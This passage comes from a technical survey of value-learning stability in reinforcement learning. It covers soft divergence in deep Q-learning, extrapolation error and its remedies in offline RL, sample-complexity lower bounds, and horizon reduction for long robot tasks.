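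This makes 336 settings. They ran each one three times on each of 57 games, for a total of 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames each.

Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. Van Hasselt and colleagues called any estimate with |Q| > 100 soft divergence. Soft divergence was common, and estimates often rose above a million. But they typically fell back below 100 later, and they did not grow without bound in any run.

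The test for unbounded growth was whether a run produced numerical errors (NaNs), which is a weak test when the optimiser is Adam. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. With its usual settings and the step size of 0.0001 used here, no weight could move by more than a few hundred over a whole run, however large the TD errors were. In the two-state example, an ordinary gradient step grows in proportion to the weight, so the weight grows exponentially. Adam prevents this, so the absence of NaNs is little evidence of what plain gradient descent would do.

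The rate of soft divergence depended strongly on the target. The four versions differ in which network chooses the next action and which one supplies its value:

| Target | Chooses the action | Supplies the value | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current | current | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | old copy | current | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | old copy | old copy | among the lowest |
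| Double Q-learning | current | old copy | about 10% |

Inverse double Q-learning reduces overestimation but still bootstraps on the network it is updating. It removed almost half of the soft divergence, so maximisation bias caused much of it. Taking the value from the old copy of the network reduced soft divergence much further.

The three parts of the triad had these effects:

| Change | Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
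|---|---|---|
| From 1-step to 10-step returns | 94% → 21% | fell |
| From small to larger networks | 53% → 67% | about 10% throughout |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% → 77% | 2% → 23% |

Longer returns helped with all four targets, perhaps not only because they reduce bootstrapping. In the two-state example with equal updates and γ = 0.99, 10-step returns only halve the growth rate, and growth doesn't stop until the returns are 19 steps long. Longer returns also reduce the maximisation bias. With 10-step returns, the learner takes a maximum once every ten steps instead of at every step, so if each maximum is too high by c, the total excess approaches 9.5c instead of 99c.

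Larger networks made plain Q-learning less stable, although they also achieved the highest scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable, reasoning that a more flexible network would behave more like a table, which cannot diverge.

Settings with soft divergence generally scored worse, but some Q-learning agents had estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, presumably because the errors preserved the ranking of the actions. The best setting overall used plain Q-learning without a target network, plus 10-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. A target network is therefore not essential if something else limits the errors. The runs were too short to reach top scores, so a different setting could be best for longer training.

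### Why the estimates come back down

Van Hasselt and colleagues used the two-state example to show that a target network cannot prevent divergence by itself. With γ = 0.9 and equal updates to both states, w grows by at most 8% while the target network's copy of w stays fixed, as in one round of fitted value iteration, but each refresh of the copy allows another 8%. With α = 0.1 and a refresh every 100 steps, w takes about 900 steps to double, compared with 18 without a target network.

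They then changed the estimates to w(1+u) and w(2+u), where u is a second learnable parameter that starts at zero. This does solve the problem, as the values at first seem to diverge but then return to zero.

We can follow this by hand. For γ = 0.9 and equal updates, the average changes are

Δw = αw(0.4 + 0.3u − 0.2u²)

Δu = αw²(0.6 − 0.2u)

At first u is near zero and w grows, as in the original example. But u also rises, and does so faster as w grows. Once u passes 2.35, the bracket in the first equation becomes negative and w starts to shrink. If w starts at 1 and the steps are small, the estimate for state 2 climbs from 2 to about 10.8 and then falls to zero, while u settles near 2.9. At γ = 0.99, the estimate peaks at about 2,300 in the same calculation.

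As u rises, the ratio of the second estimate to the first falls from 2 to about 1.26, where equal updates are stable. The growth of the estimates changes u, which removes the cause of the instability. Deep networks also learn their features, and their estimates show the same rise and fall. This is therefore a plausible explanation for soft divergence, but the Atari experiments did not test whether the networks' features change in this way.

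### How far one update spreads

Achiam and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, looked at what a gradient step does to all the values at once. Let x and y be two state-action pairs. If the learner corrects the value of x by a small step with TD error δ, the value of y changes by approximately αδK(y,x), where

K(y,x) = ∇Q(y)·∇Q(x)

is the inner product of the gradients at the two pairs. This function is the neural tangent kernel. In a table, K(y,x) is 1 if x and y are the same and 0 otherwise. In the original two-state example, K(2,1) = 2 and K(1,1) = 1, so correcting state 1 moves the value of state 2 twice as far as its own.

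For the average update over all the data, the formula becomes

Q_new ≈ Q + αKD(TQ − Q)

where D is the diagonal matrix of sampling shares. Each factor corresponds to one part of the triad: K to function approximation, D to off-policy data and TQ − Q to bootstrapping.

This update shrinks the largest error if α is small enough and every pair x satisfies

(1+γ) Σ_{y≠x} |K(x,y)|d(y) < (1−γ)K(x,x)d(x)

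At γ = 0.99, the combined influence of all other state-action pairs on x has to be less than about 0.5% of x's influence on itself. Achiam and colleagues call this condition extremely restrictive, and a network that met it would hardly generalise at all. The condition therefore can't explain why DQN usually works, but it does show that strong generalisation and a high discount factor both make instability more likely.

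Achiam and colleagues also describe how the causes can reinforce each other. If a state-action pair is missing from the data, its value changes only through updates to other pairs. A network that generalises strongly may raise that value a little. Bootstrapping then passes the increase on to pairs that are in the data, and updating their values raises the missing pair's value again.

They tested the idea with an algorithm called PreQN. For each batch, it computes the matrix K(y,x) and uses it to find an update that changes each value in proportion to that value's own TD error, which cancels the spillover within the batch. It accepts the update only if the actual changes are roughly proportional to the TD errors. On simulated robot tasks, PreQN was stable without target networks or a second Q-function, and it performed near or above the best methods of the time. Since PreQN leaves out these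 usual remedies, its stability is good evidence that spillover matters. But PreQN takes a lot of computation, and it can change values independently only if the network has enough parameters. In the original two-state example, no change to the single weight changes both values in proportion to their TD errors, so PreQN would reject every update and w would never change.

### Tests against exact answers

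Nobody knows the true values in an Atari game, so in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used eight problems small enough to solve exactly, including gridworlds and a discretised pendulum. They started with fitted Q-iteration on every state and action, using the exact transition probabilities. They then added sampling and a replay buffer one at a time, so they could see how much error each approximation introduced.

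Fu and colleagues found that values diverged in only 0.9% of their experiments with function approximation. This figure isn't comparable with the 61% for Q-learning on Atari, because they used a divergence threshold of ten times a reference value and fitted the network to each set of targets before computing new ones.

Small networks often produced solutions much further from Q\* than the best approximation they could represent. This gap was much smaller for large networks. In fitted Q-iteration, the network has to represent every intermediate function on the way to the answer, which is the problem Boyan and Moore's quadratic had on the gridworld.

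Fu and colleagues found that larger networks made learning more stable, while the Atari study found that they made plain Q-learning less stable. The difference in method may explain this. A large network that fits each set of targets almost perfectly comes close to exact value iteration. DQN takes only one gradient step on each batch of 32 transitions, and a large network that has only partly fit its targets is not guaranteed to be close to exact value iteration. Both studies found that larger networks achieve better returns.

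Fu and colleagues also tested whether moving targets cause trouble by replacing the full update with a partial one:

Q ← βTQ + (1−β)Q

With exact values, moving the target only a fraction β of the way to the new estimate slows convergence, because each round multiplies the error by 1 − β + βγ instead of γ. At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, that factor is 0.999 instead of 0.99, so convergence takes about ten times as many rounds. In most cases the full update (β = 1) learned fastest and ended with the best returns. Slower targets helped only the two smallest networks, with 4 and 16 units per layer, and only slightly. This suggests that a target network mainly compensates for poor fits.

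How much the data distribution shifted between rounds had little relation to performance. Broad coverage of states and actions mattered more. Replay also reduced overfitting. Networks trained on replayed data had lower errors on the current policy's states than networks trained only on fresh data from that policy. Too many gradient steps per sample made the final policy worse. These results offer an explanation for replay's large effect in the DQN experiment that doesn't involve divergence.

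### Which findings of 2018 still hold

Bootstrapping from a separate target network still helps many algorithms, but deep Q-learning can now be stable without it. In 2024, Matteo Gallici and colleagues introduced PQN, a form of Q-learning with no target network and no replay buffer. It plays many copies of a game in parallel to get varied data and uses layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a hidden layer to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for each input. PQN was competitive with much more complex methods on Atari.

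Layer normalisation limits how estimates can grow. If it follows the last hidden layer, the vector that reaches the output has a nearly fixed length, so increasing the output weights can inflate the estimates but increasing the earlier weights cannot. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) add another limit near the input by passing the first layer's normalised outputs through the tanh function, which keeps every number between −1 and 1. This limits how much an unusual input can change the estimates.

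Such a limit helps only partly in the two-state example, where tanh turns the features 1 and 2 into 0.76 and 0.96. With equal updates, TD(0) now diverges only for γ above about 0.91, instead of 0.83, so it still diverges at γ = 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that TD(0) with tanh features converges to a fixed point, but they assume a linear output and force the weights back into a bounded set after each step. Their evidence for deep networks comes from experiments, in which the method matched or beat strong alternatives on many simulated control tasks.

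The finding on overestimation has held up well, and Deep Double Q-learning's results on 57 Atari games in 2025 support it. Longer returns are still a standard remedy, particularly for robot tasks with long horizons. The case against prioritised replay is less clear. Strong prioritisation raised soft divergence and lowered scores on Atari, but prioritised sampling was among the better choices in Fu and colleagues' small problems. Milder prioritisation, with p = 1/2 and a correction, may give most of the benefit with less risk.

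The 2018 runs were too short to provide much evidence about loss of plasticity, in which a network can become worse at fitting new targets after long training. This matters more in Q-learning than in ordinary regression because the targets keep changing. One cause is dormant units. If a unit with the usual rectifier outputs zero for every input, its gradient is also zero, so training cannot revive it. Researchers have tried resetting the whole network from time to time, resetting only the dormant units, and mixing the trained weights with random ones. Resets take a lot of computation, and the agent may temporarily forget what it has learned, which could be dangerous for a robot in the real world.

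Large value networks are still hard to train. One remedy, which Jesse Farebrother and colleagues tested in 2024, is to learn values by classification. The network assigns a probability to each interval in a range of possible values, and the estimate is the average under these probabilities. If the intervals run from −100 to 100, soft divergence as defined above is impossible, although the estimates can still be wrong. Classification also bounds the gradient at the output, which is a difference between two probabilities. With the squared error, that gradient grows with the TD error.

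Another problem is that transformers, the networks behind language models, can perform worse as Q-functions when they are larger. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained transformer Q-functions with 0.4 million to 26 million parameters on fixed datasets from simulated robot tasks in *TQL*. On one group of five tasks, the average success rate fell from 46% with the smallest network to 6% with the largest.

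They traced this to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines its inputs. Here, each number that describes the state or action is a separate input, or token. In each layer, every token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights Aⱼ that sum to 1. The entropy

H = −Σⱼ Aⱼ log Aⱼ

measures how evenly the weights are spread. With 50 tokens it is 3.9 if all the weights are equal and 0 if one token has all the weight. In larger networks the entropy collapsed. They attended to only a handful of tokens, and their value estimates jumped sharply between similar actions.

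The fix, Transformer Q-Learning (TQL), adds a term to the loss that pulls the attention entropy of each layer towards a target. The term's weight rises while the entropy is too low and falls while it is too high. With this term, performance improved by 43% from the smallest network to the largest, averaged over 25 tasks, while earlier methods got 10.6% worse on average over the same range. Removing the term from the largest network made performance much worse, which supports the view that the collapse was a cause of the failure and not just a symptom. A fixed bonus for high entropy worked less well than a target, so spreading attention as evenly as possible isn't the best choice either. TQL still uses a delayed copy of the network to compute its Q-learning targets.

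## Learning from a fixed dataset: the value of actions nobody tried

DQN trains on old transitions, but it also keeps playing, so new experience can correct its mistakes. In offline, or batch, reinforcement learning, the dataset is fixed and the agent can't try actions itself. Jiang and Xie give clinical trials and online education as possible uses, because accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build and experiments on real people can do harm.

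Q-learning seems to suit this setting because it is off-policy. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested this with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the actor-critic method on which TD3 builds. One DDPG agent controlled a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and a second agent learned only from the first one's data. There were three conditions:

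- Final buffer: the second agent trains on everything the first did in a million steps of learning, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety.
- Concurrent: both agents learn at the same time from the same growing replay buffer, but only the first chooses actions.
- Imitation: the first agent is already an expert, and the second trains on a million of its transitions.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three. With the expert's data, it quickly learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

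The concurrent condition is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and data, and differed only in their initial weights and in which one acted. The second agent still did much worse in every trial, and its estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. Poor data can't explain this, because the first agent learned well from the same data.

### Extrapolation error

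The Q-learning target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′,a′), includes actions that the data may never show in state s′. The network estimates their values by generalising from other actions. Some of these estimates are too high, and the maximum selects them. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. An agent that interacts with its environment will try the overrated action, receive a lower reward than predicted and reduce its estimate, but an offline agent never observes that reward, however long it trains.

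Suppose a single state always leads back to itself, and the agent can push with a force of 0, 1 or 2. The rewards are 0, 1 and −10, and γ = 0.9. The dataset contains forces 0 and 1 in equal numbers but never force 2. Fitted Q-iteration with the linear function Q̂(a) = c + ma can match both recorded targets exactly in every round:

| | Force 0 | Force 1 | Force 2 (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
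| True value Q\* | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Estimate, round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Estimate, round 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Estimate, limit | 18 | 19 | 20 |

The greedy agent uses force 2 forever and gets a return of −100, although always using force 1 would give 10. In the limit, the TD error is zero on every recorded transition, so the training error does not show this failure.

The estimates converge here, but they diverge if the dataset contains only force 1 and the function is Q̂(a) = wa. The target is then 1 + 1.8w, and w grows without limit, as it does in the two-state example when the learner updates only state 1.

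Fujimoto and colleagues name two further sources of error. A finite dataset gives the wrong transition frequencies when outcomes are random, and its mix of states may not match the new policy's. Reweighting the data can reduce this mismatch, but it can't add information about actions missing from the dataset.

### Three kinds of remedy

One approach is to keep the policy close to the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to propose actions like those recorded in a given state. It draws n proposals, lets a second network adjust each by at most Φ, and uses the best of them in the target:

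r + γ maxᵢ [ λ min(Q₁,Q₂) + (1−λ) max(Q₁,Q₂) ]

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are two critics' values for proposal i in state s′. A λ near 1 puts more weight on the lower estimate, which penalises states where the critics disagree. BCQ imitates the data when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when there are many proposals and Φ is large. Later methods are often simpler. For example, TD3+BC trains the actor to maximise the critic's value minus the squared distance between the actor's action and the recorded one.

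Tabular BCQ takes the maximum only over actions recorded in s′. In the force example, this gives the correct values, 9 and 10. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if transitions are deterministic and the data consist of complete trajectories, it finds the best policy that uses only recorded transitions. From any recorded state, that policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data.

Another approach is to penalise high values for unseen actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, minimises the average over the dataset of

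α[ log Σₐ exp Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,a_data) ] + ½(TD error)²

where a_data is the recorded action. The logarithm is close to the largest value in the state, so minimising it lowers whichever action looks best. The next term raises the recorded actions again, so an overrated action that is missing from the data loses the most.

The penalty also changes weights that the actions share. In the force example, a straight line always has its maximum at one end. CQL's line is still highest at force 2 if α is below 0.5, and is highest at force 0 if α is above 0.5, so no value of α makes force 1 the best. A more flexible function could lower the estimate for force 2 alone, but α would still need tuning, which is difficult when the agent can't test its policy.

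The remaining approach never evaluates an unseen action during value learning. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced by Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues in 2021, trains a separate state-value function V̂ on the recorded actions. With u = Q̂(s,a) − V̂(s), the loss is τu² if u is positive and (1−τ)u² if it is negative. The target for Q̂ is r + γV̂(s′), which contains no maximum over actions. At τ = 0.5, V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1, V̂ approaches the highest Q̂ among them. In the force example, V̂ is 10τ, or 5 at τ = 0.5 and 9 at τ = 0.9.

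IQL still needs a safe way to choose actions. A line through the correct values of 9 and 10 for forces 0 and 1 predicts 11 for force 2, so a greedy agent would still choose force 2. IQL therefore trains its policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose Q̂ exceeds V̂ by a larger margin.

### How the methods compare

In Fujimoto and colleagues' tests, only BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. One task used 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time. Plain imitation beat BCQ only on the clean expert data. On Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that standard methods did worse than the single policy that had collected their data. A version of BCQ for discrete actions did best, and the strongest methods also had stable value estimates.

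In Kostrikov and colleagues' comparison, IQL and CQL performed about equally on simulated running robots, but IQL was clearly better in mazes, where an agent has to combine parts of different recorded paths. This doesn't show that in-sample learning is the best approach in general. In 2023, Denis Tarasov and colleagues improved TD3+BC with deeper networks, layer normalisation and careful tuning, making it competitive with the best methods of all three kinds. In 2024, Seohong Park and colleagues found that how a method turns its values into a policy often matters more than how it learns them.

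### Coverage and the guarantee for fitted Q-iteration

The theory begins by measuring how much the data leave out. Let μ(s,a) be the share of each state-action pair in the data, and let ν(s,a) be its probability at some time step under some policy. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, define the concentrability coefficient C as the smallest number for which

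ν(s,a) ≤ Cμ(s,a)

for every pair, every policy and every time step. A small C means good coverage. In the force example C is infinite, because a policy can choose force 2 and the data never do.

A dataset can cover states and actions much more easily than whole trajectories. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the data choose between them at random. To evaluate a policy that always takes the first action for 20 steps, importance sampling needs trajectories that take that action at every step, and only about one in a million does. But half of the individual transitions use the first action, so C is just 2. The number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, which Jiang and Xie call the curse of horizon.

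Chen and Jiang proved a guarantee for fitted Q-iteration with a finite class of functions F that satisfies Bellman completeness. With probability at least 1−δ, the final policy loses at most a fraction ε of the largest possible return if the number of independent transitions is at least a constant times

C ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴)

If completeness holds, each fit can be accurate. Let η be the root-mean-square error of each fit, measured on the data distribution μ. The error is at most √C·η under any other distribution ν that a policy can produce, because no state-action pair is more than C times as common under ν as under μ.

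Let Eₖ be the largest root-mean-square distance between the k-th fit and Q\* under any such ν. The new fit has its own error, and its targets contain the previous fit's error one step later, discounted by γ. The distribution one step later also comes from some policy, so the same bound applies to it:

Eₖ ≤ √C·η + γEₖ₋₁

After many rounds, E is at most √C·η/(1−γ). Acting greedily on these values can lose up to 2E/(1−γ), so the total loss is at most

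2√C·η/(1−γ)²

With C = 4, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 4, while the largest possible return is 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The regression error η shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n transitions, which gives the sample size above. For C = 10, ε = 0.1, a million functions and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 200 million transitions at γ = 0.9 and 2 trillion at γ = 0.99, ignoring the constant factor. Because the bound is worst-case, it is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for choosing a dataset's size.

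Collecting data more carefully doesn't always make C small. In a game tree with two choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million leaves, and a policy can go straight to any of them. Any dataset has to be spread over all the leaves, so C is at least a million. Chen and Jiang also describe a favourable case, in which an agent sees varied images of a small gridworld. For some data distribution, C then equals the number of grid cells times the number of actions, however many images there are.

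### Covering only one good policy

Requiring the data to cover every policy is a strong requirement, since most policies are bad. The ratio may be small for good policies and exponentially large for others (*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, 2020). Rawat notes that a pessimistic method can compete with a given policy as long as the data cover that one policy.

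To see why, suppose that for each policy, the learner finds all the value functions consistent with the data and scores the policy by the lowest return that any of them predicts. It then picks the policy with the highest score. The chosen policy's true return is at least its score, which is at least the score of any other policy π. So the chosen policy's true return can be lower than π's by at most the difference between π's true return and π's score.

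Jiang and Xie show that the estimated return of π minus its true return equals the average Bellman error over the state-action pairs that π visits, divided by 1−γ. If the data cover those pairs well, the score of π is close to its true return. The data don't need to cover other policies well, because poor coverage can only lower their scores. But the argument requires the function class to work for every policy's values, not only for Q\*.

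### Exponential data with perfect features

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that estimating a policy's value over H steps in offline reinforcement learning can require on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples, even when the Q-function of every policy is linear in d known features and the data cover all feature directions equally. By contrast, ordinary linear regression needs only a correct linear model and data that vary in every feature direction to make accurate predictions.

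When d = 8 and H = 10, each level has four ordinary states and one special state. The data include both actions, but only from ordinary states. The special state's features are half the sum of the four ordinary states' features for the first action, so its value is twice their average value under that action. In the last level, the ordinary states give a reward of 1 or −1 with a small mean r, and the special state is worth 2r. In earlier levels, the first action leads from every state to the next level's special state. The ordinary states one level earlier are therefore worth 2r under that action, and the special state there is worth 4r, with the extra value coming from rewards that never appear in the data.

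After ten levels, the first special state is worth 1,024r. Its value is 0 if r = 0 and 1 if r = 1/1,024. In the data, these two cases differ only in the mean of the final rewards, and detecting that difference takes about a million samples. With 20 levels, it takes about a trillion. No algorithm can avoid this, because the data contain no other information about r.

With discounting, even unlimited data may not be enough to estimate values. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) shows this with two states and one feature. State 1 leads to state 2 with no reward, and state 2 leads back to itself with an unknown reward. The feature is γ in state 1 and 1 in state 2, so the true values are linear in the feature whatever the reward is. If the data contain only state 1, the Bellman equation there is γw = 0 + γw, where w is the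 weight on the feature. Every w satisfies this equation, so the data cannot determine the values.

These examples cover all the features but not all the states, so C is infinite. Wang and colleagues also showed that less severe mismatches can compound. If the evaluated policy's next-step features exceed what the data cover by a factor of at most C_h at level h, the bound on the squared error contains the product of all these factors. A factor of 1.1 at each of 50 levels makes this product about 117.

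### Two problems with matching data

Chen and Jiang had conjectured that realizability would not be enough even with a small C. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using a problem with only one real decision. In the first state, the agent can take a safe action that leads to a known reward forever, or a risky action that leads to one of very many intermediate states.

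A hidden subset of the intermediate states is "planted", and the risky action leads only to planted states. From there the agent moves to X, which gives a reward of 1 on every step, or to Y, which gives nothing. The unplanted states lead to Z or Y instead, but no policy can reach them from the start. The learner has to decide between two versions:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
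| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of the safe action at γ = 0.9 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Value of the risky action at γ = 0.9 | 2.03 | 4.05 |

The data sample planted and unplanted states equally often. The next state is X with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 in version 1 and 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 in version 2. In both versions, it is Y with probability 1/2 and Z with probability 3/8. A single reward from Z would show which version produced the data, but the data contain none, and coverage doesn't require any because no policy can reach Z. C is at most 16.

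The learner could also look for an intermediate state that appears both as the result of the risky action and as the start of another transition. Such a state must be planted, so enough matches would reveal the chance of reaching X. But with a billion intermediate states and 10,000 transitions, the expected number of matches is about 0.003. Foster and colleagues proved that the number of samples any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

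The function class contains two functions, one with the correct values for each version. Both are fixed points of fitted Q-iteration in both versions. For example, applying the Bellman operator of version 1 to the version 2 function halves the values of planted states and multiplies those of unplanted states by 1.5. The average doesn't change, so the best fit is still the version 2 function. A complete class would have to contain functions that separate planted from unplanted states for each of the exponentially many possible hidden subsets.

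More coverage makes the problem harder here, because if the data contained only states that a policy can reach, every intermediate state would be planted and the chance of X would be easy to estimate. Foster and colleagues also proved a version in which all the data come from running policies. In that version, the required sample size grows either with the number of states or exponentially with C or 1/(1−γ).

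### Which assumptions are enough

Both of Foster and colleagues' results concern data made up of separate transitions. In the problem above, a complete trajectory that takes the risky action passes through a planted state and shows whether it leads to X, so a few dozen such trajectories would settle the question. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, Tkachuk and Weisz (2024) proved more generally that if every policy's Q-function is linear in the features and C is small, the number of trajectories needed is polynomial in d, H and C and doesn't depend on the number of states. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), their assumption, linear realizability for all policies, neither implies linear Bellman completeness nor follows from it.

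Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) settled another open question in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, proving that completeness is not enough when the data cover only the best policy. In their example, one of two first actions leads to room A and the other to room B, through many intermediate states. Both rooms are worth 1 to an agent that knows what to do. The correct action in B is in the data, but the correct action in A is one of two that are missing from the data, so the learner would have to guess.

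The learner should therefore go to B, but it doesn't know which first action leads there. The only other clue is that the right action has a slightly higher average reward, by Δ. Finding a nearly optimal policy takes a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of 1/Δ² and the square root of the number of states. The learner can know Q\* almost exactly and still not know which policy is safe.

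Liu and colleagues then identified conditions that make the decision manageable. One is a clear gap between the best and second-best actions. For continuous actions, a suitably curved value function can replace this gap. Another condition is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, for which they reduced the required sample size from the order of 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². Their framework also gave the first sample-size guarantee for CQL beyond the tabular case.

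| Function class | Data | Enough? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains Q\* and is complete | cover every policy | yes | Chen and Jiang |
| Contains every policy's Q, linear | cover every feature direction | no | Wang and colleagues |
| Contains every policy's Q | cover every policy, separate transitions | no | Foster and colleagues |
| Contains every policy's Q, linear | cover every policy, whole trajectories | yes | Tkachuk and Weisz |
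| Contains Q\* and is complete | cover the best policy | no | Liu and colleagues |
| Contains Q\* and is complete, with a clear gap between actions | cover the best policy | yes | Liu and colleagues |

Some methods replace completeness with a second class of functions, which must represent how often a good policy visits each state-action pair compared with the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) uses such a class to relax the requirements on the value functions and the coverage. When transitions are deterministic, realizability and a small C are enough without a second class, because one observed next state gives the exact Bellman target.

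The role of completeness is less clear if the agent can collect its own data. The blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* lists as an open question whether realizability is enough for an online agent when a data distribution with a small C exists but the agent doesn't know it. Realizability is enough if the agent can return to states it has already visited, because it can then draw the second next state that Baird's residual-gradient method needed.

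## Robot tasks with long horizons: errors that add up over steps

Value learning can fail on tasks that take thousands of steps, even when the dataset is huge and varied. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) gave offline methods up to a billion transitions, about a thousand times as many as usual. Most of the methods stopped improving well short of solving the tasks. Park and colleagues attributed this to the long horizon, the number of steps over which a method has to pass values back and plan actions.

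### Four tasks and a billion transitions

In all four simulated tasks, the agent receives the current state s and a goal g, which it must reach in as few steps as possible. The value function depends on both, so we write it as V(s,g).

- Cubes: a robot arm moves eight cubes to given positions.
- Two puzzles: a robot arm presses buttons to solve the game Lights Out, with 20 buttons (4×5) or 24 (4×6).
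- Maze: a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze, which can take thousands of steps.

Scripts collected the data by doing things such as moving a random cube or pressing random buttons, without knowing the test goals. Park and colleagues removed other difficulties where they could, for example by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images. To check the data's coverage, they ran the same methods on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, using data from the same scripts, and the methods generally did well.

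They tested four standard methods. One only imitates the recorded actions, using a flexible generative model. The other three learn values: IQL; SAC+BC, an actor-critic method that penalises departures from the recorded actions; and contrastive RL, which learns from whole trajectories without bootstrapping. None solved all four tasks, and all scored zero on the cubes with every dataset size. On the puzzles, the value-based methods trained on a billion transitions succeeded in 12–19% of attempts. Nearly all of these successes came from one of the five test goals.

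Enlarging SAC+BC's networks 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but left success on the cube tasks at zero. Park and colleagues also tried transformers (which attention collapse may have held back), ten Q-functions instead of two, smaller learning rates, larger batches and five times as much training. Some of these changes helped in the maze, but none helped on every task. Learning values by classification made little difference, and descending the true gradient of the TD error, as Baird had proposed, achieved almost nothing.

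### The combination lock

To isolate the effect of the horizon, Park and colleagues built a "combination lock", a row of H states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. Rewards are not discounted, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left. The correct action in each state is chosen at random, so the agent has to memorise all of them.

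They compared a one-step deep Q-network with one that used 64-step returns, for H from 256 to 4,096. Each learner had a dataset with uniform coverage for its own kind of update, so missing data can't explain the difference. As H grew, the one-step learner's success rate fell faster. The two learners had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner's value estimates were much less accurate, and the errors in those estimates grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, smaller learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

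A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let e(k) be the error in the value k steps from the goal, and suppose each fit misses its target by b, always in the same direction. The one-step target contains the error of the next state, so

e(k) = b + γe(k−1), which gives e(k) = b(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ)

An n-step target contains the error of the state n steps later:

e(k) = b + γⁿe(k−n), which gives e(k) = b(1−γᵏ)/(1−γⁿ)

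Without discounting, these errors are kb and kb/n. In a lock with 4,096 states and b = 0.01, the one-step learner's error reaches about 41 and the 64-step learner's reaches 0.64, although both have a TD error of 0.01 everywhere. If the errors in each backup were independent and averaged zero, the typical total error would grow only with the square root of the number of backups. But maximisation bias pushes errors upwards, and a network's fitting errors can be similar in neighbouring states.

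Over long horizons, smaller errors in the value estimates can also reverse the ranking of two actions. The robot tasks use a discount factor of γ = 0.999. With a reward of 1 at the goal, a state 3,000 steps away is then worth about 0.05, and moving one step closer raises the value by only 0.00005.

### The price of longer returns

An n-step return includes the randomness of n steps instead of one. If the rewards are independent and each has variance σ², the sum of n undiscounted rewards has variance nσ².

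An n-step return includes the consequences of the recorded actions, even when they are poor. Suppose 10 of every 50 recorded steps are wasted. A 50-step return then counts 50 steps for progress that needs only 40, so a goal 3,000 steps away appears to be 3,750 away. A one-step learner that takes the best action at each step could avoid this bias.

The combination lock largely avoids this problem. Half of the 64-step segments contain only correct actions, and the other half only wrong ones. After a wrong action, the return includes 63 further mistakes, so the target is 63 too low, but this only makes the wrong action look worse. The experiment therefore shows how much it can help to use longer returns under favourable conditions.

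The best n varies between setups. Park and colleagues used n = 50 successfully in the humanoid maze, but *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) found that n-step learning there stopped improving at n = 4 and then got worse. The paper's method keeps the usual TD update and adds a penalty when two estimates along a trajectory violate an inequality that the optimal values must satisfy. For example, the value of a state can't be lower than the return the agent can expect from following the recorded actions for n steps and acting optimally afterwards. This method reached 75.7% in the maze, where one-step TD solved none of the five goals.

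### Shortening the policy's horizon as well

Even with perfect value estimates, a policy has to learn which action to take for each combination of state and distant goal. In a maze, the right first step may depend on the whole layout. A hierarchical policy splits this problem between a high-level policy, which chooses a subgoal a short distance ahead, and a low-level policy, which chooses actions to reach it.

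Park and colleagues combined this idea with n-step returns in a method called SHARSA:

1. An imitation model proposes 32 subgoals, each resembling a state that the data reached 50 steps later (25 in the puzzles).
2. A value function picks the best of them. It learns by SARSA on n-step segments, so it never evaluates subgoals outside the data.
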